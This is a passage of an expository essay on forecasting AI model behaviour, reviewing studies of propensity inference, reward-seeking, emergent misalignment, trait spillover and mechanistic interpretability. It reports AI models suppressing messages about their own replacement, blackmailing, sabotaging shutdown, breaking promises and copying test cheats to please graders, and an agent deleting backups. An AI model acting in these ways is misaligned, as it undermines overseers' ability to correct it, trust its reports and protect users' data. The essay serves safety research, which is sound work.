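*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used controlled variation on a large scale. It placed 23 language models in 11 simulated settings, each of which offered a chance to do something that people would disapprove of. In one, the model chooses which Slack messages a chief executive sees, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam and can misfile a security alert about AI. The researchers preregistered the study by publicly recording their questions and methods in advance.

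They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, in the sense that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, human review of its actions, and whether the forbidden action would actually work. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant material, and the calendar date. The researchers set the factors at random and independently of one another, and collected 628,653 samples. They then fitted

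P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

where b is a baseline for the model and setting, F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, and each c is the estimated effect of a factor's value. In this formula, each factor multiplies the odds of the action, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds.

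The forecast depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. In the coding agent's tests, removing the backup raised the rate from 2% to 12%, which adds ten percentage points and multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The test results are consistent with either figure staying the same on live servers. Suppose the rate with a backup is 6% there. The rate without one will be 16% if the ten-point difference stays the same, or about 30% if the odds multiplier does.

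The formula also assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because the factors have about 7.4 million possible combinations and the study collected an average of roughly 2,500 samples for each model in each setting. But if a threat mattered only when nobody was watching, the formula would still estimate a single average effect for the threat, whether or not anyone was watching.

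The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect on a model in a particular setting, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time, which is some evidence that they would also increase it in a twelfth setting. Threats had less consistent effects. Together, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the formula explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%.

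The models behaved much the same whether or not the forbidden action would work, which suggests that they were not calculating consequences very carefully. This evidence is modest, because the cues were often subtle and the researchers did not systematically check whether the models had detected them.

Even a large, well-controlled effect can be easy to misread. Goal conflict had an especially strong influence on Claude 4.5 models in a setting where the user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models practically always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. The experiment correctly showed that goal conflict changed the behaviour, but a forecaster who read only the label "unsanctioned" might expect sabotage.

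### Showing that a failure exists and showing why

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour at first, so they modified their settings until some appeared. They consider this acceptable for showing that a model's safeguards can fail. One clear failure is enough to show this, however contrived the scenario. For example, models in experiments by Lynch and colleagues blackmailed an employee who planned to replace them, so their training did not reliably prevent blackmail.

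Explaining why a model misbehaved takes different evidence from showing that it did, and the search for misbehaviour can bias that evidence. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario involving a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The adjusted scenario may have produced the misbehaviour partly by chance, in which case almost any other change would also have reduced the rate. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how well results from such settings apply to ordinary use.

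The dispute over shutdown resistance shows why the distinction matters for prediction. According to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, and interpreted this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then investigated and traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. The sabotage was real on either account, but the explanations lead to different forecasts. In simplified form, three changes to the test would tell them apart:

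| Change to the test | If the cause is self-preservation | If the cause is ambiguity | If the cause is a drive to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown overrides the task | Sabotage continues | Sabotage stops | Sabotage continues |
| Shut down only after the task is complete | Sabotage continues | Sabotage stops | Sabotage stops |
| Cancel the task but leave the model running | Sabotage stops | Sabotage continues | Sabotage continues |

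Real behaviour may have several causes at once, and an explanation for "much of" the sabotage leaves room for others. Järviniemi and colleagues add that the same ambiguity affects reassuring results. A new model that rarely interferes with shutdown may care less about its own survival, or may just be less inclined to interfere with any process people have set up. These two kinds of model would behave differently if threatened in a way that didn't resemble a shutdown.

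### Changing a belief

Sometimes the relevant condition is one of the model's beliefs. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

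Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing models' beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. Some of these described graders that preferred one harmless coding style to another. Stating the preferences in the prompt might not have worked, because a model could disbelieve them or recognise a test.

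Their first design, which changed one belief at a time, failed when they tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading about a fictional EU law that favoured a certain style, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. In Woodward's terms, the change was not a proper intervention on the belief in question, because it affected the behaviour by a second path.

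The revised design puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and the developer wants the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developer doesn't) − R(developer wants f, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of outputs in style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right one, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that particular model. That is plausible, though it is also a reason not to read much into small gaps.

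The researchers tested an early and a late copy of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
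| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. In coding tasks, the gaps between the grader and other authorities grew over the run, while the gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later copies had simply absorbed the documents better.

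Someone who tested the late copy only while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have seen it break promises 9% of the time. That figure would have been accurate but a very poor guide to what the same model does when it believes otherwise. To apply the finding to another setting, a forecaster would need to know what the model believes about its grader there.

### Judges and controls

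Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned both copies in each comparison, so most side effects of fine-tuning should cancel out. Many experiments on emergent misalignment don't have this advantage. In these, researchers fine-tune a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, and find that it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. If they compare it only with the original model, two things have changed: the model has learned from harmful examples, and it has had unusual extra training.

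Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the second change by itself. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and separately on toilet-related themes. The share of coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88% with the aesthetic preferences and 4.52% with the toilet-related themes. If insecure code produced a rate of 20%, about a quarter of that might have come from fine-tuning on any odd data. The result comes from one small model, and the crude material might itself push a model towards bad behaviour. It still shows that an experiment on harmful data needs a harmless comparison.

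The measurement can vary too. Researchers often have another language model judge whether each answer is misaligned. Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers with different judges and thresholds, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Part of the range came from whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. Two laboratories could therefore report rates that differ more than threefold even if their models behaved identically. Using the same judge throughout an experiment helps, but it doesn't solve the problem if the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than in another.

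High agreement between judges and human raters offers little reassurance if the test is faulty. The DeceptionBench paper reported 97.1% agreement on its test of deception, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the test's scenarios lacked the facts needed to establish the truth.

### Questions and actions

The easiest way to vary conditions is to describe them and ask the model what it would do. One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited test, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe. A tester could carefully vary thousands of such items and find orderly patterns in the answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that these patterns may not extend to what agents do.

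They point to differences between questionnaires and working agents in what the model receives, what it can do, how long the interaction lasts and how it processes information. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will retire it tomorrow, mentions that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. A working agent might instead find a cheerful email about an upgrade among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out the email's significance or offer a choice of two responses. The agent could act through a long series of commands that each look innocent, and the software around it could supply a memory and prompt it to plan.

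In one study, software that organised a model's reasoning raised its success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that the surrounding software can change what a system is able to do, but not that it changes what the system chooses to do. Two other findings are more relevant because they concern those choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when working as agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard training from human feedback, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

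Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open. The direct test would be to present the same dilemmas to the same models in both forms and see whether the answers predict the actions.

### A condition nobody thought to vary

Tests of real actions can also omit the condition that matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated to pass the faulty test.

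Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions. In the first round the file was empty, but 33% of the agents still cheated. The cause, identified by the method of difference, was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members had an empty file and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated.

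Of the agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid varied the label on the cheat to find out why. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval clearly matters. However, after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. The code itself probably contributes to the cheating by showing agents a method that works.

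These effects have limits that the experiments don't fully explain. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted agent cheated from the start, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Some feature of the problem evidently affects whether agents cheat, but nobody has yet identified it.

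Vaid notes that most earlier research on this kind of cheating tested agents individually. A careful tester could have varied the problems, wording and programming language, repeated every run a thousand times, and produced a precise estimate for lone agents. But that estimate would have poorly predicted the behavior of a team whose members could see one another's accepted work.

Randomly varying details that seem irrelevant can catch some surprises. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the names of the tags in which models write their reasoning, and found that one name, common in published alignment tests, had a small effect on the most capable models. They could detect this only because they had included tag names among the details to vary. The owner of the coding agent knows that the tests left out live data and can allow for that, which isn't possible with a condition nobody has thought of.

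## Comparisons across models and training runs

The coding agent has never worked with live data, but other systems have. Its owner could study how other agents behaved on live servers or incidents such as the PocketOS deletion. A tester could train a copy of the agent to be reckless and see whether the tests catch the recklessness. The owner might even compare the agent to a newly hired contractor.

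All of these are arguments from analogy: two systems are alike in some ways, one behaved in a certain way, so the other probably will too. The argument is strong when the systems share whatever causes the behaviour, and other similarities add little. Suppose the owner's agent runs on a different model from the PocketOS agent but has the same permission to delete backups. The owner should worry if broad permissions caused the PocketOS deletion, but has less reason to if the cause was a quirk of Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of the mechanism, but a forecaster who lacks it can still check how well one system's behaviour has predicted another's in the past.

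### Shared data and lineage

Ten models that all behave the same way look like strong evidence about an eleventh. But if the ten have a common origin, they may be closer to one case that someone has counted ten times. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest version of this problem, in which each of n cases has the same correlation r with every other:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

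If models' results have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, testing ten or a hundred models is about as informative for estimating an average as testing 1.4 independent ones. Because related models resemble each other, ten that share a base may predict an eleventh with that base very well but be of little use for predicting an unrelated model.

Models can come to resemble each other because most learn from overlapping collections of web text, developers often build several products on one base model, and many developers train models on other models' answers. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested the effect of training on other models' answers by training copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary responses from three other models. Llama's traits tended to move towards those of the model that produced the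 responses. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B's responses and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini's, but 0.38 for Nemotron-120B's, which is no better than chance. Models may not need to share text to become similar, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a model through the scores that a judge model gives it.

### Twenty-four traits in three models

In their main experiment, Hunter and colleagues pushed models towards one trait at a time and measured the change in the others, which they call spillover. A developer who trains a model to be more cooperative will probably test whether it cooperates, but may not think to test whether it has become more vindictive.

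The study covered 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, honesty and risk-taking. It used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of that model from before its training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers had four ways of inducing a trait, though they did not use every method on every model:

- a system prompt telling the model to show the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
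- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

Another set of questions tested each trait, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each score s to a proportion q = (s + 0.5)/101 and took its logit, log(q/(1 − q)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90 to 97 counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 75. They then averaged over the questions and divided by the standard deviation for that trait, which makes different traits comparable. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

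S(A → B) = (B's score after inducing A) − (B's score before)

The analysis excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intended trait barely changed or changed in the wrong direction. In the remaining runs, the average spillover to other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the intended trait.

The researchers judged each forecast by comparing the trait pairs ranked by predicted spillover with the same pairs ranked by measured spillover. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the results for supervised fine-tuning. Its last column converts each correlation into the chance that the forecast puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order, which would be 50% for guessing. The conversion assumes roughly bell-shaped data.

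| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average effect of inducing other traits in the same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | 62% |
| Human psychology | 0.32 | 61% |
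| The model's own predictions | 0.24 | 58% |

Other models gave the best forecasts, but the comparisons were unusually close. All three models learned each trait from the same 50 answers, most of which came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one judge scored them all. Two of the three are versions of the same model. The correlation would probably be below 0.71 for models from different developers with different training data.

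The third row of the table is a reason for caution in interpreting the others. To predict how training on cooperation would affect honesty, this forecast averages the effects on honesty of training on all the other traits. It ignores cooperation, yet it does as well as the system prompts. Hunter and colleagues use the term drift for the change that is common across training runs. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model care less about the user and claim more often to be sentient, and across the 24 traits it moved the model towards the base model (a correlation of 0.88). Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant. Some of the agreement between models may therefore come from shared drift.

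For the forecast from human psychology, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the traits to established personality measures and predicted that the traits would move together as they do in people. The forecast was fairly accurate for spillover onto narcissism and power-seeking, but not for spillover onto self-preservation, where the correlation was −0.14. It was also badly wrong about cooperation. People who cooperate tend to be agreeable, but training the models to cooperate made them less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests.

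Claude made its other forecasts from descriptions of the experiment and the tests, without any results. The researchers gave it a different theory of generalisation each time, and sometimes no theory. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and none of the theories clearly improved on the forecasts made without one.

### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the forecasts

Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern of spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of that pattern was reinforcement learning on the other models, with a correlation of 0.63. Hunter and colleagues didn't test why the two methods differed. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy 50 answers written by another model, including their tone and any opinions they express, while reinforcement learning trains it only on scores for answers it wrote itself.

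Another result fits this explanation. The correlation between the effect of trait A on trait B and the effect of B on A was 0.56 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.18 under fine-tuning. If some behaviour scores well on both traits, rewarding either trait should raise the other, whereas incidental features of one set of fine-tuning answers may have no counterpart in the other set. A direct test would be to fine-tune a fresh model on the answers that reinforcement learning produced. If the spillover then resembled that of reinforcement learning, the content of the answers would probably explain the difference between the two methods.

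Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict". Forecasters who rely on theory or intuition do only modestly better than guessing, and those who have already run the same experiment on other models still put about one pair of effects in four in the wrong order. Spillover is not random, though. The traits fell into three clusters that appeared in all three models, and one of these combined narcissism, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence.

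Nobody knows how much better a forecast could be, because the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. They can't tell how much the spillover would change if they repeated the training with a different random seed. If the results of two such runs had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect forecast of the average result would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the result of a single run.

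Prediction may be easier within one model. *Persona Cartography* describes small trained add-ons that each shift a model's personality, and reports that researchers can strengthen and combine these add-ons with predictable effects. However, combining known traits in one model is easier than predicting an unmeasured trait in another.

### Benchmark scores are easier

Comparisons between models work much better for capabilities. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available, so they looked for a way to fill in the rest. They found that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark were enough to predict most scores fairly well. Apart from constant offsets, the approximation is

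logit(score) ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ describe the model and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. Once other models' results have fixed the benchmark numbers, a few scores from a new model are enough to estimate its own two numbers, which then give all its remaining scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted benchmark scores for 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release. With five known scores for each model, the median error on the others was 4.83 percentage points. For comparison, changing the software that runs a benchmark can move a score by more than five points. Even when a benchmark's scores are usually predictable, the prediction can still be wrong for an unusual model.

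They also kept only one version of any model that appeared at two levels of reasoning effort. Otherwise, one version's row could be used to predict the other's, which would inflate the result.

Two factors explained over 90% of the variation in benchmark scores, while the three clusters of traits explained about half of the variation in Hunter and colleagues' data. One likely reason is that models differ in general ability, and a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. Propensities may have no equivalent. The prediction tasks also differed. Benchmark forecasters had some of the new model's own scores and predicted how it differed from other models, whereas Hunter and colleagues predicted how a model would change after training.

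Even for capabilities, the method only covers benchmarks that already have scores from other models. The owner of the coding agent could use it to estimate an unreported coding score, but not to predict how often the agent will delete live data.

### Insecure code and the persona selection model

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case in which a comparison with similar tasks would have failed to predict a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models' responses in conversations unrelated to code then included stated desires to harm people or take over the world. More programming tests would not have revealed the effect, and few people would have predicted it from the training data, though researchers still argue about how to measure it.

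Knowing that reward hacking led to misalignment in one model doesn't make it easy to forecast whether it will in another. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found strong and consistent emergent misalignment, including sabotage, after a model learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments. The post itself, as its title indicates, describes a setting in which cheating did not lead to misalignment that severe.

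A theory of how training works might explain when such effects occur. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to imitate many real and fictional characters because it has to predict what they will write. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. To predict the effect of training a model to give answer y to request x, one asks what sort of character would answer that way. The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

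In an idealised form, this is Bayes's theorem:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

For example, suppose the initial probability is 5% for a malicious programmer, who writes insecure code half the time without being asked, and 95% for an honest one, who does so 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious programmer rises to 72%. If the user instead asks for insecure code, and both characters would provide it 90% of the time, the answer doesn't help distinguish them and the probability stays at 5%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on the same insecure code does not cause broad misalignment when the prompts ask for it. They think a strictly Bayesian version is too strong to fit all the evidence.

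The theory predicts that, in settings nobody has tested, dangerous behaviour will usually have causes familiar from people, such as ambition or resentment, and that traits which go together in people will often go together in the Assistant. Someone who deletes files without asking is probably hasty in other ways, so a coding agent that does this might also skip checks and exaggerate how much it has finished. Testers could look for both behaviours on their own machines.

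Behaviour quite unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the theory. Marks and colleagues discuss several apparent examples, such as models stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or answering harmful requests when the prompt contains a particular string of gibberish. They attribute these to limitations of the underlying model, much as an author's ignorance can make an expert character say something silly. This explanation is plausible in each case, but the theory becomes hard to test if human-like behaviour counts as support for it and strange behaviour is always put down to the model's limitations.

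Hunter and colleagues provide forecasts made in advance, which are a better test. Claude's predictions were not clearly better when it was told to reason from the persona theory than when it was given no theory. The strong version of the theory also doesn't explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the same trait had such different side effects. Hunter and colleagues still consider the theory "directionally correct" because the models changed along lines that partly resemble human personality.

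The theory can also leave open which character the model is playing. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a well-informed character, Alice, who lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. The model would give the same answers in training either way. A question about the Olympics that also mentions an event from 2023 could distinguish the two possibilities, since only Alice would know about the event.

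### Which motivations training rewards

Højmark and colleagues recall a similar case from reinforcement learning, in which a game-playing agent was trained with a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both strategies earned the same reward, so the reward alone couldn't determine which one the agent would learn.

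Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalised this point in 2025 with what they call the behavioral selection model. Training strengthens whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that scores well. A forecaster should therefore ask which motivations would have scored well in training, and which of these the model was likely to have had in the first place. Several very different motivations can pass the first test. For the coding agent, suppose that training penalised deletions without permission:

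| What drives the agent | In training | On live servers |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting a high score | Asks first | May stop asking if it concludes that nothing there affects its score |
| A hidden long-term aim | Asks first, to avoid being changed | Asks until deleting something would serve the aim |
| A collection of habits | Asks first | Asks when the task resembles training, and is otherwise hard to predict |

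Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats the pursuit of reward as one of a family of motivations centred on doing well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points to signs of these motivations in current systems, which routinely write code to fit specific test cases and downplay problems in their work.

The behavioral selection model allows for so many motivations that it rules out very little by itself. A long training run would be evidence against it if a motivation kept gaining influence despite earning less reward than others the AI already had. A definite forecast also requires an estimate of how common each motivation was at the start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates why this matters with "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a pattern's starting position affects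 how much training amplifies it.

The diversity of training tasks also influences which habits an agent learns. In a simplified calculation, suppose that an agent strengthens a habit by 10% each time it is rewarded, and receives 60 rewards in total. A general habit of working out what the grader wants is useful on every task, so it grows about 300-fold. With two kinds of task, a habit specific to one of them is rewarded only 30 times and grows 17-fold. If the general habit started out 100 times weaker than the specific ones, it would still be weaker after training. With ten kinds of task, each specific habit is rewarded six times and grows only 1.8-fold, so the general habit would end up stronger than any of them.

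*Physics of RL* explores this effect in a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to become dominant. The relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how such pressures make a trait more or less common during real training. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. Those strategies are also the most likely to appear in untested environments.

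It would count against the framework if traits regularly spread when the measured pressures implied they should decline, or if narrow habits stayed dominant after variety was added. Outside forecasters would have difficulty applying the framework because the measurements come from the training run, which the developer usually keeps private. The framework also explains only how common a trait becomes in training, so forecasters would still have to work out what will trigger it in deployment.

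Recent attempts to repeat results on other models have had mixed success. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as training went on. Using the same method, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Differences in the variety or length of training might explain the different results, but nobody has tested this. Samyani and Jozdien (2026, *Beneficial Trait RL*) tried to replicate an OpenAI result in which training on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on a wide range of other tests. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their data were not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve.

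### Models trained to show a trait

When no natural example of a trait is available, researchers often train a model to have it. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority so that they could check their method, and Santos-Grueiro trained one to behave differently when a test was obvious. Such models are useful for checking a test because the researchers already know what it should find, and they have good reason to distrust it if it misses the trait.

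Success is harder to interpret. Hunter and colleagues cite a warning from Minder and colleagues that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with more general training. According to the title of Minder and colleagues' paper, narrow fine-tuning leaves "clearly readable traces" in a model's internal activity. Ordinary training covers a wide range of material, so a trait that arises from it may leave much fainter traces. A detector could therefore find the trait easily in the specially trained model and miss it in an ordinary one.

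Fine-tuning also causes drift, so a model trained to be deceptive may differ from the original in ways unrelated to deception. Hunter and colleagues' models trained on "nothing in particular" can help separate the two effects, because they show some of what fine-tuning changes when there is no target trait.

The coding agent's owner could train one copy to delete live data whenever a task is urgent, and another on the same amount of harmless material. If the tests flagged only the first copy, that would show they can detect this kind of recklessness when it is strong enough. They might still miss a weaker tendency in the original agent, or one triggered by something other than urgency. The experiment also wouldn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce a reckless agent, because the owner made this one reckless on purpose.

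## The case for explaining behaviour by its mechanism

A tester who builds a reckless copy of the coding agent knows why that copy deletes files, but nobody knows why the original agent usually asks before deleting anything. An explanation might show whether the original will keep asking when it is working with live data.

Behaviour can be explained in two ways, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished in 1984. A causal explanation identifies what triggered the behaviour, while a constitutive explanation describes the parts of the system that carry it out, what each part does and how they work together. Craver, Glennan and Povich illustrate constitutive explanation in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the cause and comes before the response. The constitutive explanation describes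 the stages of the response itself: touch-sensitive neurons, including one called ALML, turn the pressure into an electrical signal, other neurons relay it, and muscles contract so that the worm moves backwards.

"There was no backup" would be a causal explanation of a deletion by the coding agent, if experiments confirmed it. A constitutive explanation would describe what happened inside the model between reading the task and issuing the command. Craver and colleagues stress that a mechanism is always for a particular behaviour, so there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. Likewise, a researcher might understand how the agent writes a loop without knowing how it comes to ask permission.

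### Mutual manipulability

Any one behaviour may involve only some of a model's parts, so researchers need a way to find them. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a part of the system that shows the behaviour.
2. Some change to what the component does changes the behaviour.
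3. Some change to the behaviour changes what the component does.

A car's brake light meets the third condition, because it comes on when the car brakes. It fails the second, because removing the bulb doesn't affect the braking. The worm's gut might meet the second condition, because damaging it might leave the worm too weak to back away, but it fails the third, because touching the worm's head doesn't affect the gut. Craver treated a component as irrelevant if neither kind of change had any effect, and left the matter open if only one did.

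Several critics, including Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini, object that the third condition is incoherent. In Woodward's sense, an intervention on one thing with respect to another must affect the second only through the first. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's response, so nobody can change the response first and have that change then affect the neuron. David Lewis similarly pointed out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause you to say its first half. According to Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, no account then available was consistent with all three of Craver's own claims: that experiments spanning whole and part reveal the components, that these experiments are interventions, and that wholes and their parts don't cause each other.

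Craver and colleagues answer the objection by intervening on the start of the process instead of on the whole. The revised test has three experiments:

1. Touch the worm's head while blocking the neuron. The worm should fail to back away, or do so differently.
2. Stimulate the neuron directly. The worm should back away.
3. Touch the head and record from the neuron while the worm backs away. The neuron should fire.

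If all three experiments work, the neuron lies on the causal path from the touch to the retreat, provided that its activity in the first two matches its activity in the third in kind and strength. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme artificial stimulation can kill the neuron, but that doesn't mean brushing kills neurons. A researcher who pushes a component of an AI model far outside its normal range risks the same mistake. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet say in general how close the match must be.

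The revised test can confirm that a component is involved, but a failed test doesn't show that it isn't. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, so the first experiment would detect nothing. Similarly, if an engineer disables a component that seems to drive the coding agent's deletions and the deletions continue, a second component may have taken over. The test also misses parts that the mechanism needs but that never change. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, but pedalling doesn't alter the bracket and adjusting the bracket doesn't move the bicycle.

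The most important limitation for a forecaster is that Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events and left its extension to general types for later work. The three experiments show that the neuron took part in those retreats by that worm, but not whether it will take part under new conditions.

### Two mechanisms for asking permission

Suppose every test prompt for the coding agent began with the same header, which named the practice machine. At least two mechanisms could explain why the agent usually asked before running a destructive command. In one, a component represents the command as destructive, and its activity leads the agent to ask. In another, the agent recognises the header from its training exercises, where it earned rewards by pausing at certain commands, and the header triggers that habit.

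Both mechanisms fit all 3,000 test results, but experiments on the components could separate them:

| Experiment | If the agent responds to destructiveness | If it responds to the header |
|---|---|---|
| Block the "destructive" component on a test machine | Stops asking | Keeps asking |
| Activate that component during a harmless command on a test machine | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Block the component that recognises the header on a test machine | Keeps asking | Stops asking |
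| Move the agent to a live server, where prompts have no header | Keeps asking | Stops asking |

The main argument for using mechanisms to extrapolate is that the owner can run the first three experiments without risking live data, and their results are evidence about the fourth. If the owner knows which parts produce the behaviour, and those parts work the same way on the live server, the owner can predict what the agent will do there.

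Deleting the header from half the test prompts would be a much easier way to tell the two mechanisms apart, but only someone who already suspected the header would try it. A researcher who starts from the agent's request for permission and works backwards through the model might find the component that detects the header without having suspected it.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a real case involving CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had given no reason to expect this. Researchers found units inside CLIP that responded to both pictures and written words, which made its behaviour around labels easy to explain and predict. The case is stronger evidence for forecasting if researchers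 tried the labels because they had already found the units, but Kästner and Crook leave the order unclear.

### The extrapolator's circle

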